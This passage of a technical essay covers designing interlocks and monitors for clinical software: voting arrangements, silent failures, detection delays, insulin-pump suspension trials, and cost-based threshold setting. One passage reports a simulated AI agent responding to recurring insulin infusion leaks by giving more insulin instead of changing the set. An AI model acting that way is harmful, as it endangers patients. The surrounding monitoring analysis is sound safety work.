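Compared with a single monitor, the two-of-three vote makes false trips 17 times rarer and missed faults seven times rarer, but it requires building and maintaining two more monitors.

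The vote also affects the delay. Suppose three monitors would detect a fault after two, three and nine hours. The interlock would trip after two hours if it needed one detection, after three if it needed two, and after nine if it needed all three. A two-of-three vote is therefore not delayed by one slow monitor.

Shared causes of failure undo much of this gain. Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed share of each monitor's failures has a cause common to all the monitors. If that share is 10%, then 0.5% of faults go undetected however many monitors there are. The one-of-two arrangement misses about 0.7% of faults instead of 0.25%, and the two-of-three vote misses 1.1% instead of 0.73%. On the scale in IEC 61511, that would move the vote from the second safety level back to the first. Shared causes also make false trips almost six times as common when two monitors must agree.

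Shared causes are easy to overlook in a hospital. Three monitors might all read lactate from a data warehouse that converts units automatically, while the sepsis score reads the raw feed. If the units in the raw feed changed, none of the monitors would detect the fault. A winter wave of very ill patients could also shift all three signals at once and cause a false trip that voting among the monitors would not prevent.

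Chemical plants give interlocks their own sensors, separate from those that control the process. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant with 11 interlocks. In one simulated fault, the control system reads the reactor pressure as 1.2 bar too low, but the interlocks still receive the correct pressure because they use the simulated plant's true state. Real interlocks rely on sensors that can also fail, so the simulation shows the best case for separate sensors.

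It also shows that a timely trip may achieve nothing. An interlock can command the hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault keeps it from opening more than 20%. In a hospital, the interlock might stop new scores while a paging system keeps sending the old ones. Although the detection delay would be short, the response would never be complete.

The simplest form of redundancy is a second sensor. Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, describe a patient who wears two glucose sensors. Pressure on a sensor can make it read too low, and a difference of more than 20 mg/dL between the two reveals the problem. However, the difference does not show which sensor is wrong, so an interlock would have to treat both readings as unreliable. The invented hospital could compare laboratory lactate with results from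 a ward blood-gas analyser, as long as the analyser sends its data by a different route. The two results would differ ninefold in the first patient to have both tests.

### When the monitor fails silently

A monitor can fail while its display still shows normal operation, for example because its data feed stops or an update disables the rule that triggers the trip. In safety standards, this is known as a dangerous undetected failure, and usually only a test or a real fault reveals it.

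Suppose a monitor fails silently once in ten years on average and the hospital tests it every quarter. A failure happens on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for about six and a half weeks. The fraction of time the monitor is not working is roughly the failure rate times half the test interval, or 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.25%. With monthly tests it would be about 0.4%, and with yearly tests about 5%. If the monitor misses 5% of faults when it works, it misses 6.2% overall with quarterly testing.

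When one of three monitors in a majority vote fails silently, the interlock trips only if the other two both agree. This two-of-two arrangement misses 9.75% of faults, almost twice as many as a single working monitor.

Many designs trip the interlock when a regular "alive" signal from the monitor stops. A monitor failure that would have been silent then causes a false trip, which is better if it happens only once in ten years. But the signal shows only that the program is running. To check that the monitor would detect a fault, the hospital could feed it a copy of last week's lactate results divided by nine and see whether it trips the interlock.

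### Measuring delay against a deadline

A safety engineer wants to know how many faults lead to a trip in time. For their power-line simulations, Oelhaf and colleagues report the median and 95th-percentile delays and the share of faults that had not led to a trip within 40 milliseconds.

| Detector | Median delay (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Faults not tripped within 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0% |
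| Neural network | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.23% |
| Current imbalance (conventional) | 10.2 | 20.7 | 25.5% |

The median times of the three machine-learning detectors are within about half a millisecond of each other, but at the 95th percentile, logistic regression is almost six times slower than the decision trees.

Percentiles, like a mean delay, can mislead because they leave out faults that never produced a signal. The conventional detector's 95th percentile is only about half the deadline, but it would exceed 40 milliseconds if it included all faults. The share of faults that don't trigger a trip in time is therefore the most important of the three figures.

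The delays also exclude communication, computing time and the opening of the circuit breaker, so a detector that took the full 40 milliseconds would leave no time for the response. A hospital should likewise subtract its response time from the time to harm before setting the monitor's deadline.

Oelhaf and colleagues set their thresholds in the order statisticians use, first allowing one false signal per 1,000 healthy readings and then picking the threshold that missed the fewest faulty ones. On new episodes, 17 of the 60 trained detectors exceeded this limit, the worst reaching 1.9 times the allowed rate. A safety engineer could use the same data in the reverse order, for example by first requiring a trip within 40 milliseconds for 99.9% of faults and then choosing the threshold with the fewest false trips.

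### Resetting without repeated trips

A sensitive threshold lies close to normal readings, so a signal can easily hover around it. If the interlock resets as soon as the signal recovers, it may trip repeatedly. The usual remedy is a reset margin. In the plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate, the reactor normally runs at about 336 kelvin. An interlock stops the heating at 348 kelvin and cannot reset until the temperature is below 345. Even then, it stays latched (tripped) until it receives an explicit request to reset.

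Suppose the hypothetical hospital's interlock trips when the share of patients flagged by the sepsis score falls below 5%, and the next four daily readings are 4.9%, 5.1%, 4.8% and 5.2%. If the interlock resets as soon as the share rises above 5%, it trips twice, and clinicians receive a doubtful score again after each reset. If it cannot reset until the share reaches 6.5%, it trips once. This margin also makes each stop longer, including false ones.

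A score that has been off for two days flags nobody, so the signal in this example would disappear after the trip. The hospital would have to keep running the score in shadow mode to find out when the share had recovered.

A simpler method is to block further alarms for a fixed time. Howsmon and colleagues describe an older glucose alarm that sounds at 305 mg/dL and then cannot sound again for at least six hours. This limits repeated alarms but hides any new fault that starts in those hours.

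### Insulin pumps that stop on their own

Some insulin pumps already have an interlock that can stop delivery without human approval when a glucose sensor's reading falls to a set threshold. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and many use a pump that delivers it under the skin all day. If the pump delivers too much, the patient's blood glucose falls, which can cause seizures or coma, and at night the patient may not notice. The interlock guards against a dangerous state of the patient rather than a software fault, but the trade-off between early and false trips is much the same.

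Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested this feature in live care. In their three-month trial, ASPIRE In-Home, they randomly assigned 247 patients aged 16 to 70 to a pump with the automatic stop or a similar pump without it. All wore glucose sensors and had had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. The trial was open-label, so patients knew which pump they had. The stop initially triggered at 70 mg/dL and halted insulin for up to two hours.

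Episodes of low glucose at night fell to 1.5 per patient per week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A measure combining their depth and length was 37.5% lower. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over several months, stayed about the same in both groups, so the stops did not worsen overall glucose control. No patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that can occur when insulin runs short. Four patients had a severe episode of low glucose, all in the control group. If the stop made no difference, all four would fall in that group by chance about 7% of the time, so this result is weaker than the others. Medtronic, which makes the pumps, funded the trial, and some of its employees were investigators.

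The pumps stopped 2.08 times per patient per day. No ward would tolerate a sepsis score that switched off so often, but most of these stops disrupted treatment very little. More than half lasted less than five minutes, probably because patients noticed them and restarted the pump, and 9.4% ran for the full two hours. The trial cannot show how many stops were false because the investigators had only the sensor's own readings. Earlier work had found a mean sensor error of 13.6%. With an error of that size, the sensor can read 69 mg/dL when the true value is 80, and the pump stops.

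The results also show why the threshold has to be above the harmful level. Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, so the response time is long. At the end of the two-hour stops at night, a third of the readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours after the pump had restarted, 26% of readings were above 200 mg/dL, although the investigators did not know whether the patients had eaten.

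A safety stop can gain time by acting on a forecast. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review, describes an early roadmap that began with stopping insulin when glucose was low, then moved to predictive algorithms and to systems that adjust the background dose continuously. Most current commercial products make these continuous adjustments. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that automated delivery cut the time young people spent with low glucose by 0.32 percentage points and raised the time in the target range by 11.5 percentage points. Those trials tested complete systems, so they do not show how much of the benefit came from stopping insulin.

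### Detecting a failed infusion site

In the ASPIRE trial, three cases of severe high glucose came from a different fault, in which the infusion set stopped delivering insulin properly. The set carries insulin from the pump to a small tube under the skin, and that tube can slip out or leak while the pump keeps recording every dose as delivered. Without insulin, ketoacidosis can develop within hours.

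In a US survey reported by Hughes (2023) in *Detection of insulin infusion site failure*, 41.4% of pump users said they had at least one infusion site failure a month, and they usually noticed only because their glucose was high. Pumps can monitor back-pressure in the tube, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many failures do not trigger the pressure alarm. *insulin pump infusion set failure*, an analysis of 22,741 sets from two clinical trials, found that patients removed 3.3% of them early after prolonged high glucose. By then, their glucose had been above 250 mg/dL for a mean of 5.1 hours.

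Howsmon and colleagues designed an algorithm to detect these failures sooner and tested it on recorded patient data. It adds up how far average glucose over the last hour exceeds the average over the last 24 hours, much as a CUSUM does. It also checks whether the estimated insulin in the blood is at least 40% above its usual level, and whether glucose is still rising. The alarm sounds only when all three conditions hold at once, which reduces false alarms but delays detection until the last condition is met.

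In the three datasets, the algorithm detected 71% to 73% of failures, with median delays of 210 to 280 minutes and about 0.28 false alarms a day. One dataset covered 276 patient-days and 15 failures. The algorithm caught 11 of them and gave about 74 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight was real. The median delay in this dataset was 210 minutes, so with a deadline of three and a half hours, only about six of the 15 failures would have triggered an alarm in time.

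These delays are uncertain because nobody knew exactly when each failure began. A team of engineers and clinicians chose each onset afterwards, usually at the last low point in the glucose curve. The miss rate also depends on how soon staff stepped in. Missed failures had lasted a mean of 4.9 hours and detected ones 10.6 hours, so the algorithm might have caught more failures if staff had waited, but waiting would have been unethical.

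The main problem is that meals also raise glucose, and a lower threshold would not solve it. For patients who had recorded their meals, about 80% of the false alarms came within two hours of eating. Meneghetti, Dassau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients Using Sensor Augmented Pump*, got better results by analysing recorded data in a different way, detecting 15 of 20 failures with only 0.08 false alarms a day, or one every 12 or 13 days. On average, the alarm would have come about two hours before the patient's set was replaced. This figure measures how much sooner the method would have acted than people did, rather than the delay from onset, so it is little help in judging whether the method would meet a deadline.

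Faults can also recur. *DiabAgent* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI agent controlled the insulin of a virtual adolescent whose infusion site leaked repeatedly. The agent changed the infusion set about 12.75 hours after the first leak began. The leak returned twice, and both times the agent gave more insulin instead of changing the set again. An evaluator who looked only at the first leak would have recorded a success.

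### When a clinician stands in between

One can object that advice software often has no fixed time to harm. An insulin pump acts directly on the patient, but clinical decision support works through a clinician, who may notice a wrong score, ignore it or act on other signs. The same fault could therefore hurt someone within an hour on one ward and nobody on another. The thyroid reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital failed for more than three years, and any harm would have depended on how many doctors ordered the test without it.

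A hospital can set a deadline for each use by asking how soon a patient could be injured if nobody noticed the fault. The interlock has no time at all to catch advice to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, because that advice should never reach the screen. The deadline might be a few hours for a sepsis score and several weeks for a yearly thyroid reminder. Assuming that nobody notices is quite realistic for missing alerts, because the clinician has nothing to question, as they would with an alert that looks wrong.

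Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, propose deadlines of this kind for care robots. They argue that limits should be set for each task, because the same robot may deliver a meal, where a failure is inconvenient, and help a patient from bed to wheelchair, where a failure can injure someone. During the wheelchair transfer, if the patient tilts more than eight degrees off the planned path, the robot must begin to support them within 150 milliseconds. It must respond to an unexpected force within 200 milliseconds and pause within 500 milliseconds when the patient shows distress. Noise in the force sensors must cause fewer than one needless interruption per 100 transfers. A robot that fails any critical requirement cannot be certified, however well it does on the rest.

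The numbers are only proposals. The paper is a draft from a company that develops governance tools, and its authors tested no robot. They would also accept as few as 15 simulated falls as evidence that the robot misses no falls, but 15 is far too few to show that.

Setting a deadline for advice software also requires a judgement about how much risk of harm to accept. A chemical engineer can often avoid this judgement because a tank bursts at a certain pressure, whereas a faulty sepsis score does not become dangerous at a particular hour. Suppose the fault would injure one patient every five days on average. The chance of an injury is then about 5% in the first six hours and 18% in the first day. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance, its deadline is six hours. A hospital with ten times as many patients would reach 5% after about 37 minutes, although the risk to each patient is the same.

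## Setting the threshold by what each error costs

Decision analysts argue that a hospital can't set the right threshold until someone has compared the harm from false trips with the harm from late detection. Statistics alone can't show whether the deadline should be set at a 5% chance of injury rather than 1% or 20%, or whether one false trip a year is a better limit than three. If a false trip means ten minutes with a paper checklist, the ward could accept many more of them in return for faster detection, but if it leaves forty patients unwatched overnight, one a year may be too many.

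The idea is old in manufacturing. In his 1931 book, quoted by Baudin (2024), Shewhart called for balancing the cost of looking for trouble that isn't there against the cost of overlooking real trouble. Later engineers put figures on both costs. *Control charts* uses estimates of the costs of false alarms, missed faults and sampling to set a chart's limits and the times between samples. SAS calls this approach "economic design" and says it aims for the lowest long-run average cost.

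### The yearly cost of a threshold

For an interlock, the basic sum has two parts:

Yearly cost = false trips a year × cost of one false trip + faults a year × mean delay in days × cost of one faulty day

Only the ratio of the two harms affects the choice of threshold, so a hospital can call the harm of one faulty day 1 unit and express the harm of a false trip in the same units. Suppose the invented hospital expects one fault of one standard deviation every two years and runs the earlier CUSUM on one reading a day. The theoretical run lengths below come from SAS, which calculates them numerically, and they agree with Siegmund's approximation to within about 1%.

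If a false trip costs 1 unit, the sums are:

- h = 3: 3.10 × 1 + 0.5 × 6.40 × 1 = 6.30
- h = 4: 1.09 × 1 + 0.5 × 8.38 × 1 = 5.28
- h = 5: 0.39 × 1 + 0.5 × 10.38 × 1 = 5.58

The middle threshold is cheapest. The same sums with a cheaper and a dearer false trip give different answers:

| Threshold h | Yearly cost if a false trip costs 0.3 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **4.1** | 6.3 | 12.5 |
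| 4 | 4.5 | **5.3** | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | **6.4** |

Raising the threshold by one unit adds two days to the delay. With one fault every two years, that costs 1 unit a year, so the increase is worthwhile as long as it saves more than 1 unit a year in false trips. At the best threshold, false trips therefore cost about 1 unit a year in total, whatever each one costs. In the three cases above, the totals are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 units.

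The same calculation can be run backwards to find how much harm a threshold implies a false trip does, even if the people who chose it never considered the question. With one fault every two years, a hospital that allows one false trip in ten years acts as if a false trip did as much harm as ten days of the fault. A hospital that insists on a mean delay of three days, and so accepts 24 false trips a year, acts as if a false trip did about as much harm as 40 minutes of the fault. Either judgement could be correct, but the staff who chose the threshold should be able to defend it. This is the best argument for setting thresholds by comparing harms, because it applies equally to people who fix a false-trip rate and people who fix a deadline.

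Some faults never cause a trip, so the sum needs a third part:

\+ missed faults a year × cost of one missed fault

The mean delay covers only the faults that the interlock catches. Suppose one fault in ten leaves the monitored signal unchanged and lasts 60 days, until a clinician notices. The interlock then misses 0.05 faults a year at 60 units each, which adds 3 units to the yearly cost whatever the threshold h. A second monitor on a different signal could reduce this amount, and would be worth up to 3 units a year, less the cost of its own false trips and delays.

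The third part also helps in choosing a voting arrangement. In the earlier example of two independent monitors, letting either one trip the interlock caused about seven more false trips a year than a single monitor and cut the share of missed faults from 5% to 0.25%. With one fault every two years, that prevents one missed fault in about 42 years. If the delays are equal, the second monitor is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least 300 times as bad as a false trip.

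A constant daily penalty is a simplification, because the tenth day of a fault may do more harm than the first. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a penalty in which each day counts for a fixed multiple of the day before, and mentions healthcare as a field where a fault can set off such a cascade. If each day's penalty is 20% larger than the last, an eight-day delay adds up to 16.5 units instead of 8. The best monitor for this penalty, judged by its worst-case average, is a CUSUM that adds a small constant to every reading. For the worked fault, the constant lowers the allowance k from 0.5 to about 0.32. A fixed deadline is the extreme case, where delay carries no penalty until a certain hour and an enormous one afterwards.

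### Tripping on the probability of a fault

The yearly sum compares thresholds for a given chart, but it doesn't show that the chart is the best choice. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, treated the onset of the fault as random and found that the method with the least delay tracks only the probability that the fault has already begun.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule for daily readings. Let p be yesterday's probability that a fault is present, and ρ the chance that one begins on any given day. The monitor first allows for a new fault, then takes the day's reading into account:

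q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

L is how many times more likely the reading is with a fault than without one. For a fault of one standard deviation, L = e^(z − 0.5), where z is the standardised reading. The CUSUM adds this exponent, z − 0.5, to its running sum each day.

With one fault every two years, ρ is 1/730. Suppose engineers have just checked the system, so p starts at zero, and the new laboratory analyser then produces the same seven readings as before: 1.4, 0.2, 1.9, 0.8, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.7. The probability of a fault is 0.3% on the first day, then 0.4%, 1.9%, 2.8%, 8.3%, 7.7% and 22%.

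The losses from each error determine where in this sequence to trip. The expected loss from tripping today is the loss from a false trip multiplied by 1 − p, the probability that nothing is wrong. The expected loss from waiting is the loss from a faulty day multiplied by p, plus whatever the hospital can expect to lose later. Waiting has the lower expected loss when p is close to zero, and tripping does when p is close to one. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the better choice changes at a single value of p, provided that the readings are independent and ρ is constant. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) sets up the same comparison for a signal monitored continuously.

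In Shiryaev's original problem, monitoring ends at the first trip, whereas a hospital resets the system and continues monitoring. For a hospital, a rough calculation puts the best threshold for the fault in the worked example at 8% if a false trip counts as a loss of 0.3 units, 22% if the loss is 1 unit and 46% if it is 3 units. The interlock would therefore trip on the fifth day with the 8% threshold and on about the seventh with the 22% threshold. A CUSUM with h = 3 or h = 4 trips on the same days.

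If a false trip and a faulty day are equally bad, tripping at a 22% probability of a fault does the least total harm. One more reading seldom settles whether there is a fault, so a hospital that waits to be more certain will usually wait for several days, all of them faulty if the fault is real. Tripping this early means that about two-thirds of trips are false, since the hospital has 1.1 false trips and half a fault a year.

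A hospital that cannot accept this can set a higher level. If the interlock trips only when p is at least 99%, at most 1% of trips can be false. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, with a fault of one standard deviation and a 1% daily chance of onset, the true shares were a little over half of this limit:

| Trip when the probability reaches | False trips, share of runs | Mean delay in readings |
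|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 18.6 |

Whether Shiryaev's rule detects a fault faster than a CUSUM depends on when the fault begins. Halme and Koivunen simulated both for a fault of half a standard deviation, with every monitor set to one false alarm per 1,000 readings. The CUSUM was fastest when the fault began at the start, but Shiryaev's rule was faster for many later onsets.

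The rule also needs a value for ρ, which a hospital with no recorded faults has to guess. A guess ten times too high has the same effect on the interlock as lowering the CUSUM threshold by about 2.3 units.

### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Even at its best threshold, an interlock may do more harm than good. An evaluator can check this by calculating a break-even rate, the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on the monitor is no worse than ignoring it.

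*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold this way for simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A monitor watches each attempt at a task. When it predicts failure, the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the robot tries again. The paper measures all costs in resets and counts the time a typical successful attempt takes, 97 steps, as a tenth of a reset.

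One of the monitors raised an alarm when the robot arm had made no progress for a while. With one of the two robot models, about 13.7 of every 100 attempts would fail, and each failing attempt would run to the 220-step limit unless stopped. The monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, or about 12, at step 133 on average. Each catch saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so the total saving was about 1.08 resets per 100 attempts.

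The other 86.3 attempts would have succeeded. A false alarm in one of these cost a reset and a whole new attempt, minus the time saved by cutting the good attempt short, which comes to about 1.24 resets. The saving of 1.08 resets could therefore pay for only 0.87 false alarms, or 1.01% of the successful attempts. As a formula:

Break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × d × s / c

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures caught, s is the saving from each catch, and c is the cost of a false alarm.

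The monitor's real false-alarm rate was 7.25%, seven times what it could afford. Using it cost 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. The researchers had aimed for 5% when they set the threshold, but even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could have afforded only 2.8% to 3.3%. Nobody could have seen this from the usual measures. Across all the monitors in the study, measures of detection and timing approved of them in 61 of 75 comparisons, while the cost calculation approved of them in none of 15. (The comparisons overlap, so the counts are descriptive.)

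Monitors did better where failures were common. In one condition where 34% of attempts failed, a monitor that read the robot model's internal signals saved a small amount. The higher failure rate, p, explains this because it raises p / (1 − p) in the formula from 0.16 to 0.52.

Only the method carries over to medicine, because the numbers come from simulations in which the researchers chose the penalty for each error instead of measuring it. Every failure was a robot running out of time, so a late stop wasted steps but injured nobody, and false alarms were bound to look harmful by comparison. In a hospital, catching a fault could prevent far more harm.

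The invented hospital can do the same calculation per year. If staff would take 30 days to notice the fault without an interlock, a CUSUM with h = 4 prevents about 21.6 faulty days per fault, or 10.8 units a year. If a false trip counts as 1 unit, the interlock would break even at nearly 11 false trips a year, and the hospital would have about one. If staff would notice the fault within five days, the interlock would usually trip too late to help, and its false trips would make it a net loss.

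### Letting the software act only where it is reliable

The consequences of each error can also determine which individual outputs a system may act on alone. The safety-aware ROC framework in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's scores into three ranges. The model may rule out disease without a human if the score is below a lower cutoff, and rule it in if the score is above an upper cutoff. Cases between the two fall into a gray zone and go to a clinician. The gray zone acts as an interlock that blocks individual outputs, with human review as the fallback.

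Clinicians can set the cutoffs by stating how often a negative or a positive result has to be correct. The framework then searches recorded cases for the widest ranges that meet both targets. Clinicians can instead assign a value to each of five outcomes: a correct positive, a correct negative, a false positive, a false negative and a referral to a human. For each pair of cutoffs, the framework multiplies each value by the number of cases with that outcome and adds up the results. It then picks the pair with the highest total.

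If missing a case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and reviewers miss nothing, automatic rule-out is worthwhile only for a patient whose chance of disease is below 1%.

Stricter targets enlarge the gray zone, which Kim and colleagues treat as a drawback because it leaves more cases undecided. They measure the zone by multiplying the share of healthy patients whose scores are too high to rule out illness by the share of ill patients whose scores are too low to rule it in. In simulations with 10,000 scores per model, two models had the same area under the ROC curve, 0.960. With no errors allowed in either automatic range, their gray zones measured 0.709 and 0.344, so the first left much more to humans. The product can be small even when half of the healthy patients fall in the zone, if few ill patients do. The share of patients sent for review, which the researchers also report,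 is easier to use for planning staff time.

The researchers also compared two FDA-cleared tools for breast cancer on 1,000 recorded mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer. The first tool had the better area under the curve, 0.928 compared with 0.882. But when no missed cancers were allowed among the cases ruled out, it could clear only 167 women, while the second could clear 290. At looser targets, below 95%, the first tool needed less human review. Which tool is better therefore depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an extra human review.

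Depending on the values chosen, the best policy for the same tool can be extreme in either direction. When Kim and colleagues treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy for the first tool ruled out nobody and sent all but the most certain positives to a radiologist. When they penalised false positives instead, the tool ruled in a case only if the result was certain, leaving many others undetected.

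These results are weaker than they look, because the cutoffs depend on a few cases at the ends of the score range and the researchers chose the cutoffs and counted the errors on the same data. Even without that problem, finding no cancer among 290 women is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. In the full study, 40% of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the reliability of a positive or negative result changes with that share. Kim and colleagues tested other shares only by resampling the same cases, and they call for prospective studies.

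Human reviewers make errors too, so the value assigned to referral should account for them. The radiologists who originally read these mammograms also struggled with the gray-zone cases.

### When the costs are guesses

One objection is that hospitals don't know these costs. *Economic models and process quality control* (1986) presents an economic model for control charts that needs nine cost parameters, and a simpler one that needs five inputs from the user. Even a factory would struggle to supply nine, and a hospital would find it harder because it must also put a price on harms such as a missed case of sepsis. A threshold calculated to one decimal place from such figures may look more precise than it is.

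The two errors also affect different people. Patients bear most of the harm of a late trip. A false trip takes up nurses' and engineers' time and leaves patients without a working score. Kim and colleagues note that cases in the gray zone become daily work for clinicians and an expense for the health system. The effects also differ in timing. Baudin points out that in factories, a false alarm sends a team on a pointless search right away, while a missed one causes trouble later. Staff who set a threshold by experience will therefore notice the false trips first. Adding everything into a single total hides these differences and allows many small inconveniences to outweigh one serious injury.

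Decision analysts reply that a hospital needs only a range for how bad a false trip is compared with a day of the fault, because each threshold stays best over a fairly wide range. In the worked example, with h limited to whole numbers, h = 3 is best when a false trip is as bad as 0.15 to 0.49 days of the fault, h = 4 from 0.49 to 1.4 days, and h = 5 from 1.4 to 4 days. A hospital that judges a false trip to be about as bad as one day of the fault, give or take a third, can therefore choose h = 4.

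Choosing the wrong threshold often adds little cost. If the hospital picks h = 4 and the true cost of a false trip is 0.3, its yearly cost is 9% above the best possible. If the true cost is 3, its yearly cost is 17% above the best possible, whereas with h = 3 it would be nearly double the best possible. When the costs are very uncertain, h = 4, the middle of the three thresholds, is the safest choice.

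The hospital can use the same method to check whether a conflict of interest affects the decision, by asking nurses, engineers and patients for their own weights and repeating the calculation with each. If nurses say 1.2 and patients say 0.6, their weights differ by a factor of two but should lead to the same threshold. If they say 3 and 0.3, the threshold depends on whose weight is used, and no calculation can decide whose should count. A hospital that does not want savings in staff time to offset injuries can first set a limit on the risk to patients, then minimise the total loss within that limit.

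Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested their guess at the value of the robot's time by varying it tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 resets for a typical successful attempt. The no-progress monitor produced a net loss at every value they tried.

The frequency and size of faults matter as much as the costs. With two faults a year instead of one every two years, all the cost ranges above quadruple, so the threshold should be h = 3 if a false trip costs 1 unit. The same happens if the fault is half as large but does as much harm per day, because the delay grows faster with the threshold. A hospital should vary the frequency and size of faults as well as the costs.

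Sensitivity analysis cannot make a calculation reliable when its inputs are almost unknown. If a false trip might do as little harm as a tenth of a day of faulty operation or as much as ten days, the best interlock could be one that trips falsely every six weeks or one that does so every ten years. Only measurements of the harm from false and late trips could narrow that range.

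## Warning or stepping down instead of stopping

Designers can reduce the harm of a false trip, which the cost calculation treats as fixed. Instead of stopping the software, the monitor can warn clinicians, limit what the software may do or hand the case to a person. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of attention, and patients keep a working score. A hospital can tolerate more of these false alarms, so it can lower the threshold and learn of real faults sooner. A person may also know things that the monitor can't measure, such as that the laboratory installed a new analyser yesterday.

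*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for pilots. A pilot who no longer understands what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or disengage it, until the situation is clear again.

In the invented hospital, an intermediate step could work better than leaving the sepsis score on unchanged or switching it off. The lactate fault makes the scores too low, so a high score is still a good reason to see the patient, but a low score is no longer reassuring. Switching the score off would lose the alerts that still work. The hospital could instead keep those alerts and have nurses use the paper checklist for everyone else.

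### What a cheaper alarm buys

In the worked example, the best threshold was h = 4 when a false trip did as much harm as one faulty day. Now suppose the monitor sends a warning instead, and a false warning does only a tenth as much harm. The best threshold falls to h = 2. Siegmund's formulas give these theoretical values:

| | Automatic stop, h = 4 | Warning, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one false alarm, in faulty days | 1 | 0.1 |
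| False alarms a year | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| Mean detection delay in days | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Yearly cost, before any reaction time | 5.3 | 3.1 |

The warning comes four days sooner, and the yearly cost falls by about 40%. But a monitor that only warns stops nothing until a person acts, so it is not an interlock. Each day staff take to act on a real warning adds half a unit to the yearly cost, so the warning is the better choice if they act within about four days on average.

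A fast fault leaves much less time to spare. For the lactate fault, an automatic stop had to trip by 05:15 to prevent an injury. If the night nurse needs 40 minutes to notice a message, reach an engineer and get a decision, the monitor must send its warning by 04:35. The 05:00 check would be early enough for a stop but too late for a warning. Designers should add this reaction time to the response time, using the figure for a busy night rather than the average.

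### A second opinion on each scan

Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model warns about individual results. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five other models, each with a different architecture, examine the same scan. The number that agree with the main model, from none to all five, indicates whether the radiologist should have more, the same or less confidence in the result. The radiologist can then accept the result, look again or ask a colleague. The monitor needs nothing from the main model except its answer, so it works with commercial products whose inner workings are secret.

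The researchers used nearly 3,000 recorded studies to weigh the errors caught against the false alarms, meaning warnings about correct results. When the main model reported a bleed, the benefits of the warnings substantially outweighed the false alarms, however common bleeds were among the patients. When it reported no bleed, warnings brought modest gains if bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

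Some invented figures show why. Suppose the main model finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly reports one in 5% of healthy patients. The monitor warns about 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones. For every 1,000 scans:

| Patients with a bleed | Main model's answer | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Bleed | 39 | 2 |
| 2% | No bleed | 1.6 | 93 |
| 30% | Bleed | 28 | 27 |
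| 30% | No bleed | 24 | 67 |

When 2% of scans show a bleed, the main model misses two bleeds in 1,000 scans, so nearly every warning about a negative result is false. The monitor gives about 58 false alarms for each missed bleed it catches, compared with fewer than three when 30% of scans show a bleed. Whether 58 is too many depends on how much work each false alarm creates. If a second look takes one minute, a radiologist spends about an hour for every extra bleed found, which many hospitals might accept. Hospitals could also set separate thresholds, for example warning about a positive result when two of the five models disagree with it, but about a negative result only when all five do.

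Fang and colleagues found that the monitor tends to make errors on scans that radiologists also find hard, such as those with very faint bleeds. Radiologists also had trouble with the gray-zone mammograms, so handing cases to them probably helps least where help is most needed. The monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, and each new clinical task requires its own labelled training data.

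### Separate decisions on the new model and the current one

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, applies graded decisions to whole models that developers retrain on new data. It makes two assessments with each new batch. The first determines whether the retrained model may replace the current one, and can approve it, approve it with closer monitoring, send it to clinicians for review or reject it. The second raises an alarm if the model already in use looks unsafe. Separate assessments allow for the worst case, in which the current model is failing and the new one is no better. Rolling back to the current model would then be useless, and the hospital would need a different fallback.

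The researchers tried this with a sepsis model on recorded data from 20,336 intensive-care patients. They rejected a new model if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it found, was below 0.65. Clinicians had to review it if its sensitivity was below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first approved model's 0.723. A drift score measured the share of input variables whose distribution had changed significantly. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 led to closer monitoring, and a score above 0.90 set off the alarm.

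The first six rounds used unaltered data and led to six approvals and no alarm. The researchers then designed the remaining batches to produce each of the other outcomes:

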